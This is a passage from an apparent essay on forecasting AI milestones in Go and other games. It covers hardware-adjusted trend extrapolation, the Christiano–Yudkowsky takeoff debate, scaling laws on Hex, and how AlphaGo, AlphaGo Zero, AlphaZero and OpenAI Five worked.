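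Brundage accepts that Yamashita would probably have revised his forecast because of the slowdown if he had redone it in early 2015. But he doubts that any extrapolation would have given ten years or more, especially one that included the last few months before the AlphaGo news. In a few months, Darkforest, a program written by one or two researchers at Facebook, gained two or three ranks and reached a solid 5 dan. Zen reportedly reached 7 dan by adding neural networks. Brundage's doubt is reasonable for anyone who trusted the long-run rate, but an extrapolation that gave more weight to the years since 2012 could have given ten years.

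### Adjusting for hardware, data and effort

All these extrapolations assume that Go programs will keep coming from small projects with modest hardware. Brundage analyzes how surprising AlphaGo looks without that assumption.

Most of Brundage's evidence concerns hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo in many configurations, the smallest of which used 48 processors and one graphics chip and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Across this range AlphaGo's rating rose from around 2,200 Elo to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength, with no change in the underlying method. Brundage could find no established Go program that ran on more than about 36 processors, though Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics chips.

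A version rated 800 points higher should win about 99 games in 100. At the 230 points per amateur rank that Silver and colleagues used, 800 points is about three and a half ranks, which Go programs normally took three and a half years to gain. Comparing AlphaGo's largest version with Crazy Stone mixes the work of a large team that had a great deal of computing power with that of a small team that had little. Brundage concluded that observers should keep at least two records, one for each kind of team.

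Brundage also adjusted for AlphaGo's training data and its team. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games played on KGS, and he thought this data might account for part of its strength, although he had not checked what other programs had trained on. He expected a large team that included experts on computer Go to make faster progress than one or two people. After all three corrections, he still thought AlphaGo was impressive, but he was no longer sure that it had departed from the trend.

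Brundage also used the hardware results to make a forecast. DeepMind had run its tests at two seconds per move, while the match against Lee Sedol would allow closer to five minutes. Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics chips and extended the line to the equivalent of that extra thinking time. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

Going from two seconds to five minutes multiplies the computation by 150, a little over seven doublings. If the line began at the largest tested version, it implied fewer than 70 points per doubling. Grace had reported gains of around 100 points per doubling for earlier Go programs, but the gains shrank as programs got stronger. Brundage knew that returns might diminish here too, and he defended the method by saying that "naive models often beat no models". AlphaGo's 4–1 win fits the projection but is not a strong test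 of it, because DeepMind had also spent five months improving the program itself, as Brundage had expected.

His correction for hardware explains after the fact why AlphaGo was so strong, but a forecaster in 2014 would have needed to know that a company was about to use many times more computing power on Go than anyone before it. Hardware also doesn't explain everything. By August 2016 Zen held 8 dan on KGS with four graphics chips, according to *Zen19K 8d* (2016), a forum thread. Later that year, also on four graphics chips, it won one of three games against Cho Chikun without a handicap, and in July 2017 it beat another 9 dan professional in two even games. Zen had by then added a value network, the component that DeepMind had described in January 2016. The new method let a small machine play at a level that none had approached using the old method.

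### A sudden jump or a neglected problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo in 2021 as part of a longer debate over whether AI will improve gradually or in abrupt jumps. Yudkowsky took the program as evidence for jumps. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes, quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance." He argued that AlphaGo had many technical forerunners, but that they would not form a smooth path up to it on a graph of playing strength.

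Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. In his account, programs had gained about a stone a year since 1980 and stood at 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years later was four or five stones stronger, with one stone coming from extra hardware. The best humans were only another stone or two ahead. He attributed the remaining excess over the trend to a well-funded company starting work on Go, which very few people had been working on before. A commenter on the debate made the more general claim that a measure tends to improve steadily when many people are already working hard to improve it, a condition Go did not meet before 2014.

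Yudkowsky's best reply was that Elo was the obvious measure, and that somebody who converted it into stones might have searched in hindsight for a scale on which the past looked predictable. He also doubted the starting point, since the 5 dan rank might depend on narrow conditions such as fast games. Both objections are fair, because the choice between stones and Elo moves the extrapolated date from 2016 to 2020, and Zen did play about a stone better in fast games.

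Christiano answered that the graph he relied on predated AlphaGo, so nobody could have chosen its unit to make AlphaGo look predictable. He had first estimated that DeepMind's 2017 self-play program was about five years ahead of the trend, but he revised this when he redid the calculation in Elo. The program was rated 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in five, which put the program 11 years ahead. After allowing for hardware and for the tendency of self-play to exaggerate ratings, he settled on "probably 10 years ahead" and agreed that this was a lot more than five.

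Yudkowsky's case also has a weak point. On the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result, he wrote on Facebook that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, citing the paper. But the paper's figure of a decade was based on what people had expected, and the result was much less far ahead of the measured trend.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's 2020 timeline, has a standard way of measuring such jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* divides the progress made since the last data point by the usual yearly rate, then subtracts the number of years that passed. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago, normally rises by two a year and now stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

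When the method is applied to Go, the result depends mostly on which past period one takes as normal, a choice that AI Impacts leaves to judgement. The four-stone games of 2015 put the best programs at about 5½ dan on Wedd's scale, and AlphaGo was at 9 dan or above in March 2016, a gain of at least 3½ stones in roughly half a year. At one stone a year, that is a discontinuity of three years. But Zen took almost four years to go from 6 dan to 7 dan in fast games, and at that rate, about a quarter of a rank a year, the same jump is a discontinuity of 13 years.

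AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* covers 37 technological trends and reports ten sudden jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that each equaled between ten and a hundred years. In chess, the largest jump AI Impacts found was four years, in 2008. By these standards, a jump of three years for AlphaGo would be unremarkable, but one of 13 years would be exceptional for a game. AI Impacts' list of promising research projects, quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, names Go as a particularly important case to check, "adjusted for hardware".

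Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what AlphaGo implies for later advances. Even if Christiano is right that neglect explains AlphaGo, Yudkowsky could ask why the next important advance should not also come from a neglected area. He thought it too hopeful to assume that investors will always spot a promising technology early and smooth out its progress, and pointed out that even heavily traded financial markets move abruptly when news arrives late. Christiano replied that neglect becomes rarer as the stakes rise, since more people compete to make each improvement first. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors or aircraft, and he pressed Yudkowsky to name something in the near future on which their views would differ. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is closer to Christiano's view. It finds no argument strong enough to raise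 the probability of a large jump above the very low rate seen across all technologies, though it treats the question as open.

On both views, it is hard to predict the date of a milestone from a graph of past strength, because the graph doesn't show when new funding or a new method will arrive. Go programs received both at the same time.

### Predicting large systems from small ones

Once a method exists, its future performance may be much easier to predict. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this with AlphaZero on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder in regular steps by enlarging the board.

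Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions of them at various stages of training, and had the versions play one another. An older program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating to zero. For each board size he then took the best rating achieved with each amount of computation. Between the level of random play and perfect play, these best ratings follow a simple formula:

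$$\text{Elo} = 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400,$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and *n* is the width of the board. Ten times more computation therefore adds about 500 Elo points. Widening the board by one costs 430 points, and to win them back takes $10^{430/510} \approx 7$ times as much computation. A player with twice the computation of its opponent wins about two games in three.

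To test the formula, Jones fitted it to the small boards alone and used it to predict performance on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. He had not known beforehand whether performance would jump at some point, as it might if the network discovered a key idea. Instead, it improved smoothly with both computation and board size. All the training took about 500 hours on single graphics cards, so a researcher with a small budget could forecast the results of much more expensive runs.

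Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Later work makes that less likely. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, and finds that they also hold for network size. All three games are still much smaller than full-board Go.

The formula links strength to computation. To forecast a date from it, forecasters must also estimate how much computation people will buy for the task and when, and place human players on the strength scale. Jones could measure every program's distance from perfect play because MoHex supplied perfect play for comparison, but nobody knows what perfect play looks like on a full-size Go board.

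Small errors in the formula also grow over a long extrapolation. Going from a 9×9 to a 19×19 Hex board takes ten steps. If each step multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven, the larger board needs $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, times as much. A factor of six would give 60 million, and a factor of eight about 1.1 billion. These last two results differ by a factor of 18, a little more than four doublings. If the computation available for the task doubled every two years, the predicted date could move by about eight years, nearly as much as Coulom's error.

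Nobody could have drawn Jones's curves for AlphaZero in 2014, because DeepMind didn't present the method until 2017. A forecaster in 2014 could have measured how Monte Carlo programs improved with more computation. Grace's review contains such measurements, which show smaller gains from each doubling of computation. Extending those curves would have made a win over Lee Sedol seem far off and likely to require a great deal of computation. To do better, the forecaster needed early results from programs that combined search with neural networks.

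## What the AlphaGo project's record shows could have been known

In December 2014, ten months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, two teams working independently publicly released results from neural networks trained to predict the next move in recorded games between strong players. Each network played Go by making the move it rated most likely.

### The move-prediction papers of 2014

For *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network for four days on a single graphics card at the University of Edinburgh. It correctly predicted 44% of moves in games from the KGS server and 41% in professional games, compared with earlier bests of about 41% and 37%. Earlier move predictors had mostly been weak players, since a program can predict many of an expert's moves and still lose because of the ones it gets wrong. This network won 85 to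 91% of its games against GNU Go, a program without Monte Carlo search, and 12 to 14% against Fuego. Clark and Storkey estimated its rank at 4 or 5 kyu.

The other paper came mostly from Google, which had bought DeepMind that year. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on 160,000 games, using 50 graphics chips. The network correctly predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, and the expert's move was among its ten likeliest 94% of the time. Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur, correctly predicted 52% (±6 points) of the moves in a sample of the same positions.

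This network won 47% of its games against Pachi without looking ahead, while Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, a search that visits about two million positions. The network could match Pachi because experts had already done much of the searching. They choose moves using variations they have read out and years of earlier games, and training on millions of these choices builds some of the results into the network. Pachi had to compute most of this again on every turn, from simulated games in which both sides played crudely.

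Good moves can also often be recognised from the arrangement of the stones, as faces can in photographs. Each layer of a network combines the patterns that the layer below detects, so a deeper network can respond to larger arrangements. The smallest three-layer network that Maddison and colleagues tried guessed 38% of moves correctly and won 3% of its games against GNU Go, while their 12-layer network won 97%.

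The network's main weakness was that it sometimes misjudged whether large groups of stones would survive. Search is good at judging this, so Maddison and colleagues added the network to a Monte Carlo tree search. With 100,000 simulated games per move, the combination beat the network alone 87% of the time. They reported no games between the combination and other programs, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its strength. Its win rate corresponds to a lead of about 325 Elo points over the network. Pachi, also at 100,000 simulations, beat the network 89% of the time, a lead of about 365 points. The combination was therefore about as strong as Pachi, which held 2 dan on KGS, and well below Zen and Crazy Stone.

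A reader in December 2014 could see a method that did not yet beat the best programs but was promising, because bigger networks kept performing better and training had not reached its limits. Maddison and colleagues expected that, as graphics chips improved, this research would lead to "considerably stronger programs than are currently possible", but they gave no date.

Some readers went further. On 15 December, *MIT Technology Review* wrote that human mastery of Go was "about to fall" to machine learning, as quoted in American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014). The article covered only the Edinburgh network. Huang announced DeepMind's stronger network to other Go programmers four days later, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Go* (2018). The blogger Erik Bernhardsson suggested adding an evaluation function to a move predictor and using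 both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which is close to AlphaGo's design. He thought this could produce the best Go program in the world, according to daily.dev's summary of his post.

Specialists disagreed about deep networks. On the Computer-go mailing list, where Go programmers discuss their work, the mathematician Ingo Althöfer admitted in January 2016 that about a year earlier he had advised against making deep networks a central topic of a research proposal he was planning with a colleague. He called this the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life. Detlef Schmicker, another member of the list, was more hopeful. In February 2015 he posted about trying to train a network to predict who would win, as AlphaGo's value network later did.

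### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo's developers trained its networks in three stages and then built a search around them, as Silver and colleagues describe.

They began with a policy network much like the one of 2014, trained on some 30 million positions from KGS games. Let $p_\sigma(a|s)$ be the probability that the network gives to move *a* in position *s*, where $\sigma$ stands for its adjustable values. After each example, training changes these values in the direction

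$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a|s)}{\partial \sigma},$$

which makes the human player's move more likely the next time. The best version guessed 57% of moves. When he announced the result on Google's blog, Hassabis compared this with a previous record of 44%, which was Clark and Storkey's figure. DeepMind's own earlier network had already reached 55%. The policy network that AlphaGo used in the match was a smaller, faster one that guessed 55.4%, so on this measure the program had hardly improved since the 2014 paper.

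The second stage was self-play. The developers made a copy of the policy network and had it play 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Choosing among many old versions kept it from learning tricks that worked only against the latest one. After each game, training adjusted the probability of every move the network had made:

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t|s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t,$$

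where $\rho$ stands for the copy's adjustable values and $z_t$ is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Winning moves became more likely and losing moves less so. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also beat Pachi at 100,000 simulations 85% of the time, where the 2014 network had managed 11%.

In the third stage, the developers trained the value network. Their first attempt, on complete human games, failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The developers then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took just one position from each. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that the network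 was no longer memorising. Training reduced the gap between the estimate $v_\theta(s)$ and the actual result *z*:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial v_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\,\bigl(z - v_\theta(s)\bigr).$$

During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

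Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the probability that the policy network gives it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore began with moves a strong human might play and shifted towards those that turned out well. When it reached the edge of the tree, it evaluated the new position with the value network and with one quick simulated game played to the end, and averaged the two results. AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often.

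The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trained the other network to concentrate on a single best move.

### Tests with parts removed

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between complete and incomplete versions of AlphaGo and other programs. Each program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo ran on one machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips, except for the distributed version, which ran on many machines.

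| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed version | 3,140 |
| Fan Hui | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, complete, on one machine | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without simulated games | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
| Zen | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo's policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

The complete single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving them four handicap stones, although DeepMind's handicap rules made four stones worth slightly less than usual. These comparisons favour AlphaGo somewhat, because Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and Zen on eight, and neither used graphics chips. The distributed version of AlphaGo beat the single-machine version 77% of the time.

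AlphaGo without the value network is the most useful version for judging what outsiders could have known, because its main parts were a move predictor and simulated games, which Maddison and colleagues had already combined in 2014. This version beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games, and in 53% when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones. But its rating was nearly 500 points below Fan Hui's, which implies it would win about one game in 18 against him. That figure is rough, because ratings from games mostly between programs are a poor guide to results against people. The methods published in 2014 were probably enough to overtake every other program but not to beat a professional. The value network closed most of the remaining gap.

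Outsiders therefore lacked evidence that a value network would work, though some had the idea. On the mailing list, Petr Baudiš, one of Pachi's authors, was a little disappointed that AlphaGo had needed no really new machine-learning models. He attributed much of its success to computing power, but added that making a program benefit from so much hardware is itself difficult. *AlphaGo is born* (2016), a machine-learning researcher's blog post from the day of the announcement, likewise explained that DeepMind had "simply combined" tree search with deep learning, but called the result a real jump in performance.

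### What others had built by January 2016

Facebook's program, Darkforest, shows how far outsiders could get with the published methods. Its two main developers had been working on it since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), and from 31 August anyone could play against it on KGS. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained their networks to predict the next three moves instead of one. Their network guessed the immediate next move only about two percentage points more often than DeepMind's 2014 network, but it won 73% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations, compared with 11% for DeepMind's. AlphaGo's policy network did not reach a much higher win rate after self-play, at 85%.

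The best Darkforest network held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without search, and 5 dan with search and 44 graphics chips. It split two games with a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap, a result typical of the best programs since 2012. In a computer tournament on KGS in January 2016, it finished third behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu say it would have won if a bug in its time management had not made it lose a winning position against Zen. Zen reached 7 dan that same month.

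Darkforest had the same main parts as AlphaGo except the value network, and it used more graphics chips than the single-machine AlphaGo. Yet it was only about as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone, which that version of AlphaGo beat easily. Some of the difference must come from how well the teams put the parts together. Tian and Zhu later tried to copy AlphaGo's method for choosing moves in its quick simulated games. Their copy predicted expert moves slightly more often than the original, but Darkforest played worse with it than with hand-written rules taken from Pachi. Outsiders who measured Darkforest would have seen quick progress and still underestimated what DeepMind could do with the same ideas.

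Tian and Zhu also suggested training one network to predict moves and another to evaluate positions, which would have brought Darkforest closer to AlphaGo. The first version of their paper dates from November 2015, but the revised version discusses AlphaGo, so they may have added this suggestion after AlphaGo was announced.

### What only DeepMind knew

Outsiders knew that DeepMind was interested in Go, but not how much it was investing. Silver and Huang had published on the game for years, and Silver had been full-time at DeepMind since 2013, according to a timeline in University of Alberta course notes. Yet after the announcement, members of the mailing list were still guessing when the project began. One suggested early 2015, while Baudiš thought Go had been a target for most of the company's existence. The paper has 20 authors, which fits Brundage's estimate of the team's size.

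The amount of computing the project used was also private. By the paper's figures, training on 50 graphics chips took about three weeks for the first policy network, one day for self-play and one week for the value network. The total is about 1,450 chip-days, or four years on a single chip, not counting the 30 million games that the value network learned from. Clark and Storkey had used four chip-days, and a Darkforest network took four chips about two weeks, or 56 chip-days. Baudiš thought even a tenth of what the value network needed would be difficult for an individual programmer. An outsider could have worked out that Google was able to pay for this much computing, but not that it had decided to.

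The biggest secret was the result of the Fan Hui match. Outside DeepMind, Fan and the referee, Toby Manning, knew it, and the editors of *Nature* received the paper on 11 November.

Hassabis also hinted at it in public. On 21 October, twelve days after the match, he told the games writer Dario De Toffoli that "in a few months there will be quite a big surprise" about Go (*Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*, 2015). On 20 November, the technology site Re/code took a similar hint to mean that DeepMind had "cracked Go" (excerpted in the British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can't Beat*). Four days later, the American Go E-Journal reported the story to Go players in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015).

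The hint left out whom the program had beaten, and people who noticed it stayed cautious. The Go programmer Anders Kierulf mentioned it on 25 November but still asked whether Google and Facebook would "have a chance against the top programs", meaning other Go programs (Kierulf (2015), in *Go at Facebook*). On 4 December, Durusau (2015), in *[A] Game-Changing Go Engine* quoted a claim from an article about Facebook's program that the best humans beat the best programs "with ease". Forecasters on Metaculus also thought a win over a professional in 2016 was unlikely.

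It is harder to establish what DeepMind's own people expected before October 2015. *The grand challenge of computer Go*, a 2012 survey that Silver wrote with Gelly, Schoenauer and others, described Monte Carlo programs as "beginning to challenge top professional players". In their 2014 paper, Silver, Huang and two colleagues predicted stronger programs but gave no date. Hassabis already knew the result of the Fan Hui match when he gave his hint. When Huang announced the win on the mailing list, he wrote that the match with Lee Sedol would show whether AlphaGo was stronger than any human. He later added that he was not allowed to discuss how strong it had become. None of these statements is a dated forecast from before the Fan Hui match. They show that the builders had better evidence than outsiders, but not that they used it to predict the date more accurately.

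AlphaGo's developers could not foresee everything it would do either. In *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, an interview during the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis said the team had been "pretty shocked" by one of AlphaGo's moves, an invasion deep in Lee's territory.

### How close an observer needed to be

In late 2014, anyone following the literature could have seen that ten years was probably too long. The two papers reported large gains from a method that few Go programs had used, and both named obvious next steps. It would have been reasonable to forecast a few years, with wide uncertainty, but not 2015, because the combined program was still no better than Pachi. Anyone with a good graphics card could have learned a little more by training a network like Clark and Storkey's and trying to add it to an open-source program.

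By mid-2015, people could learn more about progress in computer Go by experimenting than by reading. That year's exhibition games suggested that progress had stalled, but people training networks could see their programs improve from month to month. Tests like Müller's with Fuego supported a forecast that programs would soon pass the strongest amateurs. They could not show how much a value network would add. Finding that out would have required training one at a scale that few people could afford. Only the AlphaGo team, or people they confided in, could have had good reason then to expect a win over a professional within months.

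DeepMind's program had already beaten a professional by November 2015, but the company was keeping the result secret. A reader of the public reports could have concluded from Hassabis's hint, the 2014 paper and Facebook's quick progress that DeepMind had probably built a very strong program, but could only have guessed whether it had beaten a professional. Manning knew that it had because he had been in the room, although he hadn't helped build the program. People who don't work on a system can learn about a secret result if they have access to those who know it.

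All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Most earlier promising signs in Go did not lead to a breakthrough within a year or two. Maddison and colleagues recount that researchers trained neural networks on Go by self-play as early as 1994. A 1996 program that combined a network with search reached only about 13 kyu on the full board. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever, who later worked on AlphaGo, and Vinod Nair trained a small network that matched the best move predictors of the time but could not play at any reasonable level. The 2012 survey that Silver co-wrote was optimistic about Monte Carlo search, but programs then made almost no progress against professionals for three years.

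Someone who had forecast an imminent breakthrough after each of these would have been wrong several times before being right about AlphaGo. Suppose that one in five research results as promising as those of December 2014 leads to a professional-level program within a year. The correct forecast at the time would have been 20%, but a well-informed reader who gave that figure would look far too cautious today. To find the true rate, a researcher would have to collect the equally promising projects that failed, and few people write histories of those.

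## What the builders of AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar expected

The AlphaGo team left no dated forecast from before the Fan Hui match. The builders of AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar left more of a record, because reporters had started asking what would come next and because DeepMind and OpenAI discussed unfinished projects in public. Most of their public statements are about the methods a project would need, and hardly any give a date.

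### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The morning after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol, in March 2016, Hassabis described an experiment that DeepMind planned to try in the next few months. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games. He thought a program could skip that stage and learn from self-play alone, starting with random moves. He said in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that he expected training to take longer that way, "maybe a few months", and did not expect the program to be stronger.

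DeepMind did not yet know whether a Go program could learn entirely from self-play. Hassabis was encouraged by the company's Atari programs, which had also started from random actions. But Atari players score points throughout the game, while a Go program learns only at the end whether it has won, and must then work out which of a hundred or more moves contributed to the result. Answering questions on Reddit in October 2017, Silver said that learning entirely from self-play had been "an open problem in reinforcement learning" and that DeepMind's initial versions were "quite unstable".

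Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can go wrong. If one version of a program always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, and the one after that learns to play scissors. Each version always beats the one before it, but none is any better at the game.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, got round the problem by putting tree search inside the training. AlphaGo had searched when it played matches, but the games it learned from in self-play came from its policy network alone. AlphaGo Zero also searches before every move of its training games. It has a single neural network, which takes a position and returns both a set of move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

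1. In each position, run a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the network. How often the search tries each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*.
2. Choose moves for both sides from *π* until the game ends, and record the winner as *z*, which is +1 or −1.
3. Adjust the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.
4. Play the next games with the adjusted network.

Step 3 reduces the quantity

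$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third keeps the network's adjustable values, *θ*, from growing large, which helps to stop the network from memorising particular games. Because the search looks ahead, *π* usually favours better moves than *p*. Training therefore builds some of the search's results into the network, and the improved network makes the next search better.

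Silver attributed the stability to the search. Thomas Anthony, a researcher whose group had independently developed almost the same algorithm, gave a fuller explanation in the same Reddit discussion. A network that never looks ahead can learn to steer towards positions where its opponent, a copy of itself, plays badly. A search that explores those positions tends to find the right reply before the network learns to rely on the mistake. Anthony had also tested rival explanations. His program stayed stable when he rebuilt its training data from scratch in every round, when he left out the random noise that DeepMind added to encourage exploration, and when he stopped rotating and reflecting the board. His group had already posted a preprint, so anyone following the literature could have read about the central idea without access to DeepMind.

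DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper in April 2017, about a year after the interview. In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues called this surprising, since the earlier version had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the match conditions used in Seoul, using four specialised chips against its opponent's 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the version that had defeated Ke Jie.

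Hassabis was right that self-play would be enough, but wrong about how long training would take and how strong the program would be. DeepMind tested strength directly by training an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from giving up human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the technique was more powerful because human knowledge no longer limited it. But AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design with human data. On DeepMind's Elo scale, the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master was therefore about 1,100 points stronger than the version that beat Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was about 1,450 points stronger. In a separate test, two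 changes to the network's design added around 600 points each.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi. Specialists widely believed that the traditional chess search was inherently better suited to these games than Monte Carlo tree search. There were also reasons to doubt that the network would suit chess. Rotating a Go board doesn't change what a position means, and a pattern of stones works much the same way wherever it appears. Neither is true of chess, where pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in a single turn. Silver and colleagues nonetheless used the same settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while its opponent, Stockfish, examined 70 million.

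| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The chess result was closer than 28–0 sounds. Counting draws as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64%, a lead of about 100 Elo points. In 1,200 further games starting from twelve popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. The conditions may also have held Stockfish back. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. At 70 million positions a second, it could examine 4.2 billion in the minute allowed for each move, which left about a quarter of a byte for each position.

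AlphaZero's four hours of chess training need a similar correction, because 5,000 chips were generating the games. Generating them on a single chip would have taken more than two years. An outsider with the algorithm but not the hardware could not have repeated the result in four hours.

The method also needs a game that the program can see in full and simulate exactly, millions of times. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* pointed out that many practical problems can't feasibly be simulated this way and often have unclear rules. The video games that OpenAI and DeepMind took on next could still be simulated millions of times, but they hid part of the map from each player.

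### OpenAI Five

OpenAI said in April 2019 that it had picked Dota 2 because it wanted a problem that existing methods could not solve, so that it would have to invent better ones.

The main difficulty was the length of the game. A match lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes 7.5 decisions a second, or roughly 20,000 in all, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Most of these decisions hardly matter individually, but a few affect the result half an hour later, and the learning algorithm has to identify those few.

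Researchers saw hierarchical reinforcement learning as a possible solution. An upper level picks intermediate goals, such as taking control of one part of the map, and a lower level learns the actions that achieve them. The upper level then has dozens of decisions to learn from instead of thousands. In June 2018 OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that long games would require an advance of this kind.

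OpenAI Five did without one. It learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing algorithm with no levels. PPO compares how well things went after an action with how well the program had expected them to go. The difference is the action's advantage, *A*. An action with a positive advantage should become more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, but a large change based on a lucky batch of games can ruin a good player. If *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO adjusts the network to increase the average of

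$$\min\bigl(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where "clip" replaces any *r* outside the range with the nearest end of it. With *ε* = 0.2, a common choice, the algorithm gains nothing by making a successful action more than 20% likelier on the strength of one batch. It has to collect new games first.

OpenAI added scale. In June 2018, it was using 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips to generate 180 years of Dota play every day. The program played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It used no tree search or human games, and its five networks, each controlling one character, or hero, had no way to send one another messages.

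A number called the discount factor, *γ*, sets how far ahead such a program plans. A reward that arrives *n* decisions from now counts for only $\gamma^n$ of its value. The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts for half:

$$\gamma^n = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \gamma}.$$

For *γ* = 0.998 this gives 346 decisions, or 46 seconds at 7.5 decisions a second. For *γ* = 0.9997 it gives 2,310 decisions, or about five minutes. This small change in *γ* has a large effect on distant rewards. A reward ten minutes away counts for about 1/8,000 of its full value at *γ* = 0.998 and about a quarter at *γ* = 0.9997.

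OpenAI raised *γ* from the first value to the second during training. For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* reports a later test in which OpenAI continued training an already skilled version with different planning horizons. Longer horizons won more games, with shrinking gains, up to the longest one tried, which was between six and twelve minutes. OpenAI did not need the new kind of algorithm that long horizons were supposed to require.

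OpenAI recorded its expectation only after learning that it was wrong, and a company has some reason to make a result sound surprising. But Alex Irpan, an outsider who works on reinforcement learning and blogs about it, reported the same surprise. He wrote shortly after the June 2018 announcement that long time horizons had seemed hard enough to need something besides PPO. He had also expected the five networks to need some way of communicating, until he realised that each could work out what the others had done from the game data it received. Irpan had previously thought that hardware and software contributed about equally to AI progress, but he now leaned towards 60% for hardware.

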